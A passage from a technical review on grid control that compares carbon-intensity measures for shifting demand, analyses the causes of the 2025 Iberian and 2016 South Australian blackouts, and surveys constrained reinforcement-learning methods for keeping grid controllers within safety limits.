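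The average backfired at the eastern site, probably because it describes the whole state. It falls when the wind blows in the west and north, but near the eastern site a coal or gas plant may still supply the extra power. The local price works well when it is close to zero, because the operator is then usually curtailing nearby wind power that extra demand could use. When prices are higher, coal and gas cost about the same, so the price hardly shows which of them will respond.

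The switching rule uses this pattern. At the northern site, in the months when demand minus wind and solar output is low, the data centre follows the local price if the lowest price forecast for the next day is under $2 per megawatt-hour, and otherwise follows the zone's wind and solar output. In the summer months the threshold is $10, and above it the data centre follows WattTime's estimate, which is better at separating hours when coal plants respond from hours when gas plants do.

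The researchers set the thresholds and tested the rule on the same year of data, although they also checked the rule by leaving out each day in turn. When they derived thresholds from market data alone, without the simulator, the rule still saved about 41 kt at the northern site. This makes it less likely that the rule merely fits quirks of the simulator. But the study covers only one year and assumes that the data centre has the next day's signals in advance. It also uses the same emissions figure for all gas plants, so it ignores the difference between efficient and inefficient ones.

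Following the electricity price can raise emissions on other grids. In Cote and Sun's simulation of the western states, data centres that followed the price moved work from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where cheap coal supplied the extra power, and emissions rose slightly. When the data centres followed locational marginal emissions rates instead, emissions fell by 86% to 92% of the amount predicted from those rates.

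### The case for average intensity and the limits of marginal rates

The marginal rate is in principle the right measure for a decision that moves demand between hours or regions, because it describes how the decision changes emissions. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) uses marginal rates for this reason. The main argument for the average rate is that anyone can check it. *LiteCast* (2025), which presents a forecasting method, uses the average because it is stable and observable. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for company reports, also requires the average.

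Unlike marginal rates, the average also divides a grid's emissions among consumers without counting any twice. The grid Cote and Sun studied emitted 125.9 million tonnes in a year, but multiplying each consumer's demand by the local marginal rate gives a total of 419.1 million. Their accounts balance only because they assign large negative entries to power plants and lines.

Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that marginal rates are a poor guide even for shifting demand. Nobody can observe what the grid would have emitted if a consumer had acted differently, so every published rate depends on a model, and models can disagree widely. A marginal rate also doesn't show how much power is available before another plant has to respond. Wiesner and Kao would prefer that operators publish the amount of surplus power.

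Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, measured how much the choice of measure matters, using data on the fossil-fuelled plants on PJM's grid in the eastern United States. At nine o'clock on 20 January 2025, the plant that would respond first to a change in demand in their model burned coal and emitted 0.96 t per megawatt-hour, which was the marginal rate. It could supply only 47.5 MW more. A data centre adding 100 MW would therefore have drawn the rest from a gas plant emitting 0.40 t per megawatt-hour, for an average of 0.66 t. The marginal rate overstates this average by 45%, though it is exactly right for a 100 MW cut in demand.

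Over 2025, the marginal rate for an increase of 100 MW was wrong by more than 10% in 15% to 21% of hours, depending on the month. For an increase of 1,000 MW, it was wrong by that much in 60% to 83% of hours, except in July, when it was 42%. Shi and Yan expect that including the transmission network, which the model leaves out, would make the errors more frequent. PJM's published rates also change quickly. In January 2025, at a node in Virginia's main data-centre area, consecutive five-minute rates were in the same range, such as the range typical of coal or of gas, only 49% of the time.

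The average error can still be small, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Cote and Sun added a 200 MW load at 1,000 random places and times, and the total rise in emissions was 14% larger than predicted from the marginal rates. This is accurate enough for comparing regions to build in, but an hourly schedule depends on the error in each hour.

Marginal rates can also miss emissions cuts that require a larger shift in demand. In an example from *LACE-S* (Cho, Ko and Zhu, 2026), two towns use 5 MW each, all from a cheap plant that emits 1 t per megawatt-hour. The plant supplies the second town over a 5 MW line, which is full. The second town also has a more expensive, carbon-free plant, which is idle. Moving 1 MW of demand from the first town to the second would force the carbon-free plant to start and cut emissions from 10 to 9 t per hour. But Cho and colleagues calculate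 the same marginal rate for both towns, so a consumer following that rate has no reason to move.

On a 30-bus test grid, shifting demand according to marginal emissions rates raised emissions by 0.13%, although the best possible shift would have cut them by 0.13%. Cho and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated dispatches to produce a different measure. Shifting demand according to that measure cut emissions by 0.10%, and it never raised them in 1,000 further load patterns. They trained and tested the network on the same small grid, so these results are only weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

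### The dispute over short-run and long-run rates

A lasting increase in demand can lead companies to build new plants, and in the United States many of these would be wind and solar. Short-run rates leave out these new plants. Gagnon and Cole added 31 daily patterns of demand to their planning model and compared the resulting emissions over 20 years with the predictions from each measure. The typical error was 131 kg per megawatt-hour for the long-run rate, 201 kg for the average and 476 kg for the short-run rate. Calculating the average and the short-run rate from projections for the whole period reduced their errors only to 174 and 376 kg.

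According to Gagnon and Cole, the average did fairly well by luck. Using it meant wrongly assuming that nuclear and hydroelectric plants would serve part of the new demand, but also underestimating the share of new wind and solar power, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

The dispute became public when Holland and colleagues used a short-run rate to estimate the emissions from electric cars in the United States at 591 kg per megawatt-hour. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues replied in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions* (2022) with an estimate of 286 to 336 kg, or as little as 200 kg if most drivers charged during the day.

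Bhandarkar, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?*, found a similar gap in a model of the western United States, where the long-run rate was 0.17 t and the short-run rate was about 0.51 t. In Colorado the long-run rate was negative, because extra charging led the model to build enough wind and solar power to displace some coal and gas. They also found that scheduling charging by short-run marginal rates could cause more emissions than scheduling it by price. When drivers could shift charging by up to 12 hours either way to minimise costs, much of it moved to the middle of the day, which led the model to build more solar power.

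The case for long-run rates depends heavily on planning models. Gagnon and Cole calculated the long-run rate with the same model that they used to judge it, and they tested only futures that unfolded as projected. They acknowledge that a long-run rate from a poor model could be worse than an average rate from real data. They also assumed that the grid adapts at once, although it may take several years to respond to demand that planners did not expect. They suggest using a short-run rate for those years and a long-run rate afterward.

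### What carries over to a grid controller

A controller that sets the output of every plant can add up the emissions of each dispatch it considers, including the effects of full lines, so it does not need any of these rates. Lindberg and colleagues also tested this approach, using a conventional optimiser and without shifting demand. When the dispatch program minimised emissions alone, subject to power balance, emissions fell by 6.2% and generation costs rose by 7.5%. With a carbon price of $30 per tonne, emissions fell by 4.6% and costs rose by 1.2%. Both cuts in emissions are larger than the 2.29% that the data centres achieved by following marginal rates.

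If demand is fixed and must be met in full, minimising average intensity leads to the same dispatch as minimising total emissions, because the two differ only by a constant factor. When the controller can change consumption, the two objectives can lead to different decisions. In Jiang and colleagues' first case, total emissions fell by about a fifth, but average intensity rose from 0.78 to 0.91 t per megawatt-hour. A reward based on low average intensity would have penalised this result.

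The findings on flexible demand apply most directly to controllers that have data on only part of the grid, such as those that schedule a battery or a group of car chargers. In the two-generator example, suppose a battery charges with 50 MWh in the windy hour and loses 10% of the energy before discharging in the calm hour. Charging adds 45 t and discharging saves 18 t, so the battery raises emissions by 27 t, even though it charged when average emissions intensity was low. Its controller would need a marginal emissions rate or, better, an estimate of how much emissions change when the battery charges or discharges by a given amount.

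When a controller opens or closes a line, it can change which plants respond to demand, so marginal emissions rates calculated before the switch may not hold afterwards. Simulating each action and comparing total emissions before and after avoids this problem, as long as the simulator is accurate.

Long-run effects are harder to include. A controller acts every few minutes, but Gagnon and Cole point out that a steady pattern of short-term decisions can affect what companies build. The Texas simulation shows how this could happen, since following the local price at the northern site raised the revenue of solar plants by 1.2% and lowered that of coal and gas plants by 0.7%. A controller that regularly curtailed solar power at noon could have the opposite effect, although none of these studies tested such a controller.

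A better emissions measure would not stop a controller from withholding generation that the grid needs as reserve. In the last section's reserve example, an objective based on average intensity would penalize keeping the coal plant on, just as one based on total emissions does. A marginal rate does not account for the value of the plant's spare capacity either, because it measures the emissions from one more unit of demand, not the effect of a sudden drop in wind.

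## Telling a wrong objective from other causes of failure

If a power plant stays off when the grid needs it, the controller may have had a wrong objective, a wrong model of the grid, or a false meter reading. These faults need different repairs. The objective is wrong if a controller that optimised it perfectly, with a correct model of the grid, would still have done harm. Otherwise, the fault lies elsewhere.

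### The test on the invented grid

The stated objective includes any constraints the designers wrote down. A correct model gives the right probabilities but doesn't predict exactly what will happen. By this test, the program that minimized only emissions and ran neither plant had a wrong objective, because a better solver would also have run neither.

The cause is less obvious in the reserve example, in which the wind drops while the slow-starting coal plant is off. Suppose the chance of such a drop is 1% an hour, well above the break-even of 0.3%. A program that minimises total cost should then keep the coal plant on, but any of five faults could leave it off.

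| Fault | Why the coal plant is off | What a perfect optimiser would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | The objective counts only emissions | Leave it off |
| Wrong model | In the simulator the plant starts within minutes | Keep it on |
| Conditions unlike training | The training data come from years with fewer wind farms and smaller drops | Keep it on |
| Bad measurement | A faulty signal shows the plant as already running | Keep it on |
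| Harmful interaction | The controller counts on a battery that another controller has just emptied | Keep it on |

If the chance of a drop were only 0.1% an hour, leaving the plant off would be the right decision, and a shortage would be bad luck. A controller may also have learned badly, like the ones in Pramita and O'Sullivan's experiments that ran about twice as many generators as necessary.

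Nobody has a perfect optimiser for a real grid, but engineers can approximate the test by recalculating the stated objective, with corrected data, for both the harmful action and the best safe alternative they can find. If the harmful action still scores better, the objective is probably wrong.

### Controllers that leave the simulator

Most learned controllers for grids train in simulators, so there is always a risk that the simulator is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, divides the gap between simulator and reality into model error, where the simulator was inaccurate from the start, and changes in the real system after training, such as aging equipment.

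An error in a controller's battery model can make it lose money even when its objective is right. Suppose a controller is trained on a model of a battery that loses no energy, and it buys 1 MWh at €40 to sell later at €60. If the real battery returns only 65% of the energy, the sale brings in €39 and the controller loses €1. Given the correct efficiency, a perfect optimiser with the same objective of minimising cost would have left the battery idle.

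Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025), in *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, studied this mismatch on a small grid with solar panels, a battery and a consumer. They trained controllers in an idealised simulator and adapted them to batteries with efficiencies of 80%, 65% and 50%. To correct for the wrong model, they lowered the training reward for actions leading to situations unlikely on the target system. To correct for bad measurements, they trained a second network on operating records to remove errors from sensor readings. Together, these corrections cut energy costs by up to 2.6% at 80% efficiency, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%. The target system was probably simulated too, so the experiment shows that controllers can adapt to known kinds of error, but not that they can cope with a real grid.

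Even the ranking of controllers can depend on the simulator. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) tests controllers on a virtual power plant, a group of small plants and batteries run as one. The controller with the lowest cost in a fast, simple simulator cost about 9% more to run in a detailed one, and the ranking in the simple simulator did not fully predict the ranking in the detailed one.

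A German research factory provides evidence from real equipment, though from a heating network rather than an electricity grid. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with the factory's hand-written rules. Both controlled a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. The simulated test covered 90 days, and the test on the real equipment covered three.

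| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The learned controller did better than the rules in the simulator but worse in the factory, even when measured by its own reward. A perfect optimiser of that reward would have done at least as well as the rules, so the reward alone cannot explain the result. The real runs were short and began from different temperatures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The controller did worse in the factory even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator with real data, to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

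The controller also never turned on the second heat-and-power unit and made no use of changing electricity prices. These failures appeared in both settings, so the simulator gap doesn't explain them. Lademann and colleagues attribute them to missing forecasts, the reward weights, and a discount factor that undervalued later rewards. The last two are part of the objective, so a better simulator would not correct them.

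### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, and a panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the operators' association, ENTSO-E, describes it as the first blackout caused by excessive voltage. The panel's list of causes includes plants that followed their rules while the grid failed, but no learned controller.

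Voltage rises when transmission lines carry less power. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, at a nearly constant rate, but absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Halving the current therefore cuts the absorption by three quarters.

Power on the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Bialek attributes the first oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the oscillations. Spanish operators switch these reactors by hand, and at 12:32 they had only about 58% of the reactor capacity connected. The voltage at that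 time was below 420 kV, within the normal range. The table follows the account of the final report in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and small ones by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switch off. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation. |
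| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 to 12:33:24 | The remaining connections to France open and the grid collapses. |

Renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. According to *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026), the rules set a limit of 0.98 in either direction, checked hourly. At 0.98, a solar park producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs about 10, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could tell plants to change the factor, but it sent these instructions by email and plants had a few days to comply.

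By the test, this rule was wrong, because even if every solar park had obeyed it perfectly, each drop in output would still have pushed the voltage up. A learned controller rewarded for hourly compliance would have had no reason to behave differently. The equipment could have done more, since according to Morão, 24 GW of renewable capacity was able to control voltage. In Portugal, the operator sends settings to solar plants above 1 MW in real time, and no Portuguese plant disconnected during the 78 seconds in which Spanish plants did. This is weaker evidence that real-time control works than Morão claims, because the voltage rise began in Spain, where the permitted voltage was also higher.

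Spain allowed voltages up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Operators could therefore keep the voltage within the limit and still have no margin before plants began to disconnect. The constraint had the wrong value, so this also counts as a wrong objective.

The failures at conventional plants had more than one cause. The rules required these plants to control voltage, but a plant complied if it met the operator's reference for reactive power in 75% of hourly samples, and the rules did not specify how fast it had to respond. The body responsible for penalties had never designed any. Several large plants failed to meet even the 75% standard, according to Power Magazine, so part of the fault was non-compliance. At one plant in the south, Morão reports, the problem was a missing instruction.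 Red Eléctrica had told the plant to absorb more reactive power on similar days but did not do so on 28 April, and the plant stayed at a lower default setting.

Other parts of the failure fit other rows of the fault table. Operators had no real-time figure for the gap between the reactive power they needed and what plants supplied, as pv magazine reports, and they could not monitor most rooftop solar systems. Plants interacted harmfully because each one's protection guarded only its own equipment, while every disconnection removed some reactive power absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had planned for low frequency, not high voltage, and Bialek notes that disconnecting consumers raised the voltage further. Some plants also breached a sound rule by disconnecting at voltages it required them to withstand.

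The closest thing to withheld generation was a gas plant in the south-west that Red Eléctrica had scheduled for voltage control. Its owner declared it unavailable the evening before the blackout, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Batlle, Barruso and colleagues (2025), in *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain*, cite the Spanish government's finding that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that it had scheduled enough plants, but that some did not provide the control required of them. If the government is right, the most likely fault is a wrong estimate of what the grid needed rather than a wrong objective, because Red Eléctrica was already paying plants to keep the voltage within limits. But Batlle and colleagues also describe pressure from the government and the renewable industry to spend less on such services, which could have affected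 the objective itself.

In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Either better rules or better compliance could have supplied those reserves, so this result alone does not show how much weak rules and poor compliance each contributed. The panel did not assign liability. Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026.

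### South Australia, 28 September 2016

Protection settings at renewable plants also played a part in an earlier blackout that cut off about 850,000 customers in South Australia. According to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their combined output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. At eight of them, the turbines' software counted voltage dips and reduced power once the count passed a preset number.

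Imports from the neighbouring state of Victoria rose to replace the lost power, and 0.7 seconds after the last reduction a protection scheme disconnected the overloaded link. This left South Australia about 1,000 MW short of its 1,826 MW demand, and the frequency collapsed. According to AEMO's modelling, the state would have stayed connected and kept its power if the wind farms had not reduced their output.

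AEMO had not known about the counters. They were missing from every wind farm model it had received, according to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017). AEMO's response is good evidence that the fault lay in its model rather than its objective. From 3 October it treated the loss of several wind farms as a single failure that the grid had to survive, and it limited their output until their owners had raised the preset numbers. AEMO was still aiming for a secure grid, but it made different decisions once its model was corrected.

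The turbines' own software is a different case, because its objective did not include keeping the grid supplied. The counter worked as its designers intended, and a more accurate one would also have cut the power. This kind of fault also occurs outside wind power. In a statement read to the Parliament of South Australia (2017), AEMO's head said that earlier disturbances in the state had involved coal and gas generators, and that the common element was complex control software failing to keep generators running through voltage disturbances.

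### The RAND simulations

Controllers can also do harm together when each seems acceptable alone. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studied this in a simplified grid. Some operators run generators and others, called aggregators, buy power for consumers. Each chooses an amount of power P, and its payoff u is

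- generator: u = −(αP² + βP) − λ·|imbalance|
- aggregator: u = U(P) − λ·|imbalance|

where α and β set the cost of generation, U is the benefit from consumption, and λ is a large penalty on any mismatch between supply and demand. Social welfare is the sum of all benefits minus all costs and one imbalance penalty.

At each step, the program selects one operator at random. That operator chooses option a with probability

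Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where the sum covers all the options open to it. A higher T makes the best option more likely, but poor choices remain possible. Operators without AI can choose only amounts close to their current one, while operators with AI can choose from the full range.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from 1 to 12 AI users of each type. With one user of each type, welfare rose slowly to an average of about −15,000, near the best level of roughly zero. At higher levels of adoption, welfare rose faster at first, but more runs then fell towards about −4.5 million and did not recover once they had settled there.

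Large mistakes caused the fall. An operator that can choose from the full range of amounts occasionally makes a huge error, which the others cannot compensate for one at a time, whereas an operator limited to nearby amounts can make only a small error, which the next operator can correct. Deciding more often, losing contact with the network less often, and picking the best option more reliably are also advantages of AI, but none of them caused such a fall when tested separately.

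The failure came from random errors and the lack of any coordinated way to repair them. The shared objective did not cause it, because a perfect optimiser of total welfare would have stayed near zero. Nor did operators gain at each other's expense, since in these formulas a change by one operator alters its own payoff and total welfare by the same amount.

The result is weak evidence about machine learning itself, because none of the simulated operators learns anything and "AI" here only means a wider range of choices. When Tapia and colleagues ran the original model, in which every operator has the full range, most runs that left the best level ended at the same low one. They also could not fully reproduce the results of the study they had adapted, and their model has no lines that can overload.

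### Which remedy fits which fault

A wrong objective or rule has to be rewritten, because more training or a better simulator would only help a controller reach the harmful solution more reliably. Spain was slow to rewrite its voltage rules. Red Eléctrica sent the regulator a revised procedure in July 2021, after a consultation in 2020, and the regulator approved a version within days of the government's June 2025 report on the blackout. Power Technology reports that the new rules treat renewable and other plants consistently.

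If the model is wrong, engineers need better data about the equipment, including its software settings. They can fit the simulator to measurements, or train the controller in many variations of the simulator so that it doesn't depend on any one being right. If conditions have changed since training, they can retrain the controller on a small amount of recent data from the real system. If a broken sensor or an attacker has produced bad measurements, they need more sensors and cross-checks between them. The European panel recommended that operators be able to see their reserves of reactive power in real time.

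Harmful interactions are harder to repair, because changing one controller may not be enough. One option is to limit how far each controller can move in one step. In the RAND model, this prevented the collapse, but welfare settled at about −970,000, well below the −15,000 reached in runs with one AI user of each type. The European panel similarly recommended smoothing rapid changes in plants' output.

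Adding inertia was a popular proposal after both blackouts, but whether it helps depends on the cause of the failure. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's simulations, in which even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. In South Australia, the frequency fell too fast for load shedding to stop it, and AEMO concluded that the state needed more inertia to survive being cut off from its neighbours.

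## Building limits into training and into the controller

Designers who want a controller to keep enough reserve can state how much shortage is acceptable and have the training program search for the best controller within that limit, instead of giving reserve a weight in the controller's reward.

### The constrained decision problem

With J(π) again standing for an expected discounted total, the problem becomes

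maximise J_r(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is the cost, which measures harm rather than money. The limit d is the highest expected cost the designers accept. To prevent withheld generation, for example, designers could set the reward to minus the emissions and the cost to the megawatts of missing reserve. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses the same form for local networks, with a cost based on voltage violations. A problem can have several limits, each with its own cost.

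Designers can still misspecify the objective. If they leave inertia out of the costs, training gives the controller no more incentive to preserve it than before.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The training program works with the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty per unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

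1. The controller runs in the simulator, which records its rewards and costs.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase J_r − λJ_c, as if λ were an ordinary fixed penalty.
3. The program compares the measured cost with the limit and sets λ to max(0, λ + k(J_c − d)), where k is a step size.
4. The next round starts with the new λ.

The penalty therefore rises while the controller breaks the limit and falls once it has room to spare.

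Suppose starting a gas plant for the evening costs €20,000 and avoids an expected 2 MWh of unserved demand. The designers accept an average of 0.5 MWh of unserved demand per evening, and k is 3,000. Starting the plant is worthwhile only if λ exceeds €10,000 per MWh.

| Round | λ, € per MWh | Gas plant | Expected unserved demand | Change in λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Off | 2 MWh | +4,500 |
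| 2 | 4,500 | Off | 2 MWh | +4,500 |
| 3 | 9,000 | Off | 2 MWh | +4,500 |
| 4 | 13,500 | On | 0 MWh | −1,500 |
| 5 | 12,000 | On | 0 MWh | −1,500 |
| 6 | 10,500 | On | 0 MWh | −1,500 |
| 7 | 9,000 | Off | 2 MWh | +4,500 |

Here λ serves as the value of lost load. The designers choose a quantity, 0.5 MWh, and training adjusts λ to find the penalty that produces it. This helps if they know what reliability they want but not what penalty would achieve it.

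The table also shows λ cycling from round 3 onwards instead of settling, with the plant off in one round out of four. Unserved demand averages exactly 0.5 MWh over the cycle, but a designer who stopped training after round 7 would have a controller that leaves four times the permitted amount of demand unserved. Real training changes a controller more gradually, but it can oscillate in the same way. One remedy is the PID method, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of classical control engineering. The plain method adds up past violations, while the PID method also reacts to the size of the present violation and how fast it is changing.

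### What a limit on an average allows

A controller that meets its limit may still not be one that an operator would want. For example, two controllers might each run a grid with an average demand of 5,000 MW. The first leaves 0.1 MWh unserved every hour. The second meets all demand for 9,999 hours and then leaves 1,000 MWh unserved in a single hour, which cuts off about a fifth of demand. Both average 0.1 MWh unserved an hour, or 0.002% of demand, which is the share that Australia's reliability standard allows.

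Designers can write the limit in other ways:

- A limit on every step requires cₜ ≤ d at all times.
- A limit on probability requires that the chance of any harm, P(cₜ > 0), stay below a set value.
- A limit on the worst tail applies to the average cost over the worst cases only, for example the worst 0.1% of hours. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk.

| Limit | 0.1 MWh every hour | 1,000 MWh once in 10,000 hours |
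| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of at most 0.1 MWh an hour | Met | Met |
| Never more than 1 MWh in any hour | Met | Broken |
| Some loss in at most 0.1% of hours | Broken (100%) | Met (0.01%) |
| Average of at most 1 MWh in the worst 0.1% of hours | Met (0.1 MWh) | Broken (100 MWh) |

The limit on probability favours the controller with the disaster, because it restricts how often losses happen but not how large they are. The limits on every step and on the worst tail both rule the disaster out and are closer to how operators think. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on every step describe a grid's requirements better. Researchers often use limits on totals anyway, because existing training methods handle them more easily.

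Rare events are also hard to learn from, whichever limit the designers choose, and the controller has fewer examples of them as it gets better at avoiding them. A loss that happens once in 10,000 hours appears, on average, in one of fifteen month-long training episodes. If a batch of episodes doesn't include it, the measured cost is zero and λ falls.

### RL2Grid's constrained runs

Marchesini and colleagues added two constrained versions of each of the 32 switching tasks in RL2Grid.

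The first version covers load shedding and islanding, in which part of the grid splits off from the rest. At each step the cost is

c = L + I

where L is 1 if generation is less than demand and I is 1 if an island has formed. Both are otherwise 0. The limit on the total is zero, so the controller is safe only if neither ever happens.

The second version covers line overloads. The cost at each step is

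c = Σ (O + D)

summed over all lines, where O is 1 if a line carries more than its thermal limit and D is 1 if the simulator has disconnected it after a long overload. Planned maintenance and simulated attacks don't count. The total over an episode has to stay below a fixed threshold.

The paper's main text sets the threshold for load shedding and islanding at zero, but its appendix gives 50 for these events and 0 for overloads. The appendix has probably swapped the labels, because an episode ends at the first load shedding or islanding, so the total for those events could never get near 50. For overloads, a threshold of 50 would allow a single line to be overloaded or disconnected for about four hours in a simulated month.

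Marchesini and colleagues trained a Lagrangian form of PPO, one of the standard algorithms in their other tests, on the 14-substation grid with the shortest list of actions. PPO without constraints had kept this grid running for 74% of the month on average. The constrained controllers failed to control the grid effectively, still often exceeded their limits, and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained controllers.

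Marchesini and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for this surprising result, which is that the constraints made it harder to learn to run the grid at all. That is plausible, since relieving an overloaded line takes skill, and a controller that has learned little will overload lines whatever the penalty. The set-up may have contributed in three other ways:

- With a limit of zero, the excess cost J_c − d can never be negative, so the plain update can raise λ but never lower it. Early in training nearly every episode fails, and the penalty may grow until it drowns out the reward.
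- The chosen discount factor was 0.9, so the limit hardly covers anything beyond the next hour or two.
- The fixed penalty for disconnected lines in the reward applies only to the unconstrained tasks. In the load-shedding version, no cost replaces it.

The experiment shows that adding a limit to the training problem can make a controller less safe. It covers only one algorithm on one small grid, so it does not prove that constrained training cannot work.

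### Newer training methods

In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator on grids of 36 and 118 substations. They argue that hard limits hold back early learning, because a controller that breaks one while exploring receives only a failure signal. They instead define two costs, the fraction of connection points with a voltage outside the permitted range and the fraction of lines that are overloaded. Separate networks estimate future reward and future cost.

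Zhang and colleagues also use a large language model to improve the training data. It reviews recorded actions that turned out badly and suggests better ones, which the simulator checks before the program stores them. They report longer survival and lower safety costs than with a standard algorithm or its constrained version. This is more encouraging than RL2Grid's result, though the language model's suggestions may account for part of the gain. The safety cost also ignores how far a line exceeds its limit. On a grid with 186 lines, one overloaded line adds 0.5% whether it carries 101% of its limit or 200%.

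Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and makes risky actions less likely. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, a neural network predicts the overload risk after each possible switching action. The controller considers only a short list of promising actions and shifts probability towards those with lower predicted risk. Specialised switching methods still perform better on the 118-substation grid, where the risk predictions need improvement.

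The strongest numerical results come from a local network. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) trained controllers for three power-electronic devices on a simulated 123-bus feeder. The devices move power between the three phases to even out the load, and every voltage has to stay within 3% of normal.

The design has two policies. The first proposes an action for all three devices, and a trained classifier predicts whether that action would break a voltage limit. If it predicts a violation, a second policy, trained mainly for safety, supplies a replacement. The classifier learns from the voltages that the simulator calculates after each action, and its training penalises even correct predictions if they fall too close to its decision boundary. The controllers also learn from a conventional solver's solutions.

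Hussain and colleagues trained on 56 days of data and tested on eight other days, in three-minute steps. Their violation score multiplies the total size of the violations by the average number of violations per step.

| Method | Average reward per step | Violation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, unconstrained | 0.929 | 35.010 |
| TD3PG, unconstrained | 0.935 | 4.571 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 0.933 | 5.103 |
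| PID Lagrangian | 0.933 | 0.076 |
| Two policies and a classifier | 0.957 | 0.006 |
| Conventional solver | 0.989 | Not given |

The plain Lagrangian method again did slightly worse on safety than an unconstrained algorithm. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to the amount of tuning the multiplier's step size needs. The PID version's score was 67 times lower at the same reward, so a poor result with one Lagrangian method is weak evidence about the others. The two-policy design did better still, violating the limits in 0.05% of test instances and by at most 0.4% of normal voltage. It differs from the other methods in several ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

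Hussain and colleagues introduced their score because a total can be the same for constant small violations and a rare catastrophe. But the score gives little weight to rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, the same formula would give the controller that loses 0.1 MWh every hour a score of 1,000 over 10,000 hours, and the controller with a single huge loss a score of 0.1. The largest deviation is better evidence about the worst case, though eight days of testing would probably miss a rare event.

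The design also includes a network that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. This estimate could be used to limit the risk of very low rewards, but training averages the distribution into a single number before improving the policies. The mathematical bound on violations also assumes that the classifier would approve every replacement action, but the classifier never checks these actions.

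A second paper from November 2026 replaces the average cost itself. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, estimate how soon a controller will break a limit from its present state. Their risk measure F satisfies

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x))·E[F(x′)]

where x is the present state, x′ is the next one, and s(x) runs from 0 for a safe state towards 1 for a severe violation. If s can only be 0 or 1, F is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead gives a risk of 0.37, and one 10 steps ahead gives 0.90. The controller thus receives a warning that grows while it still has time to act. F is zero only if the controller will never break a limit from that state.

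The method also uses no multiplier to resolve conflicts between reward and safety. Training calculates one change to the controller that would increase the reward and another that would reduce the risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what remains. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the combined direction increases the reward and reduces the risk if the two original directions are exact, but in practice training can only estimate them from samples.

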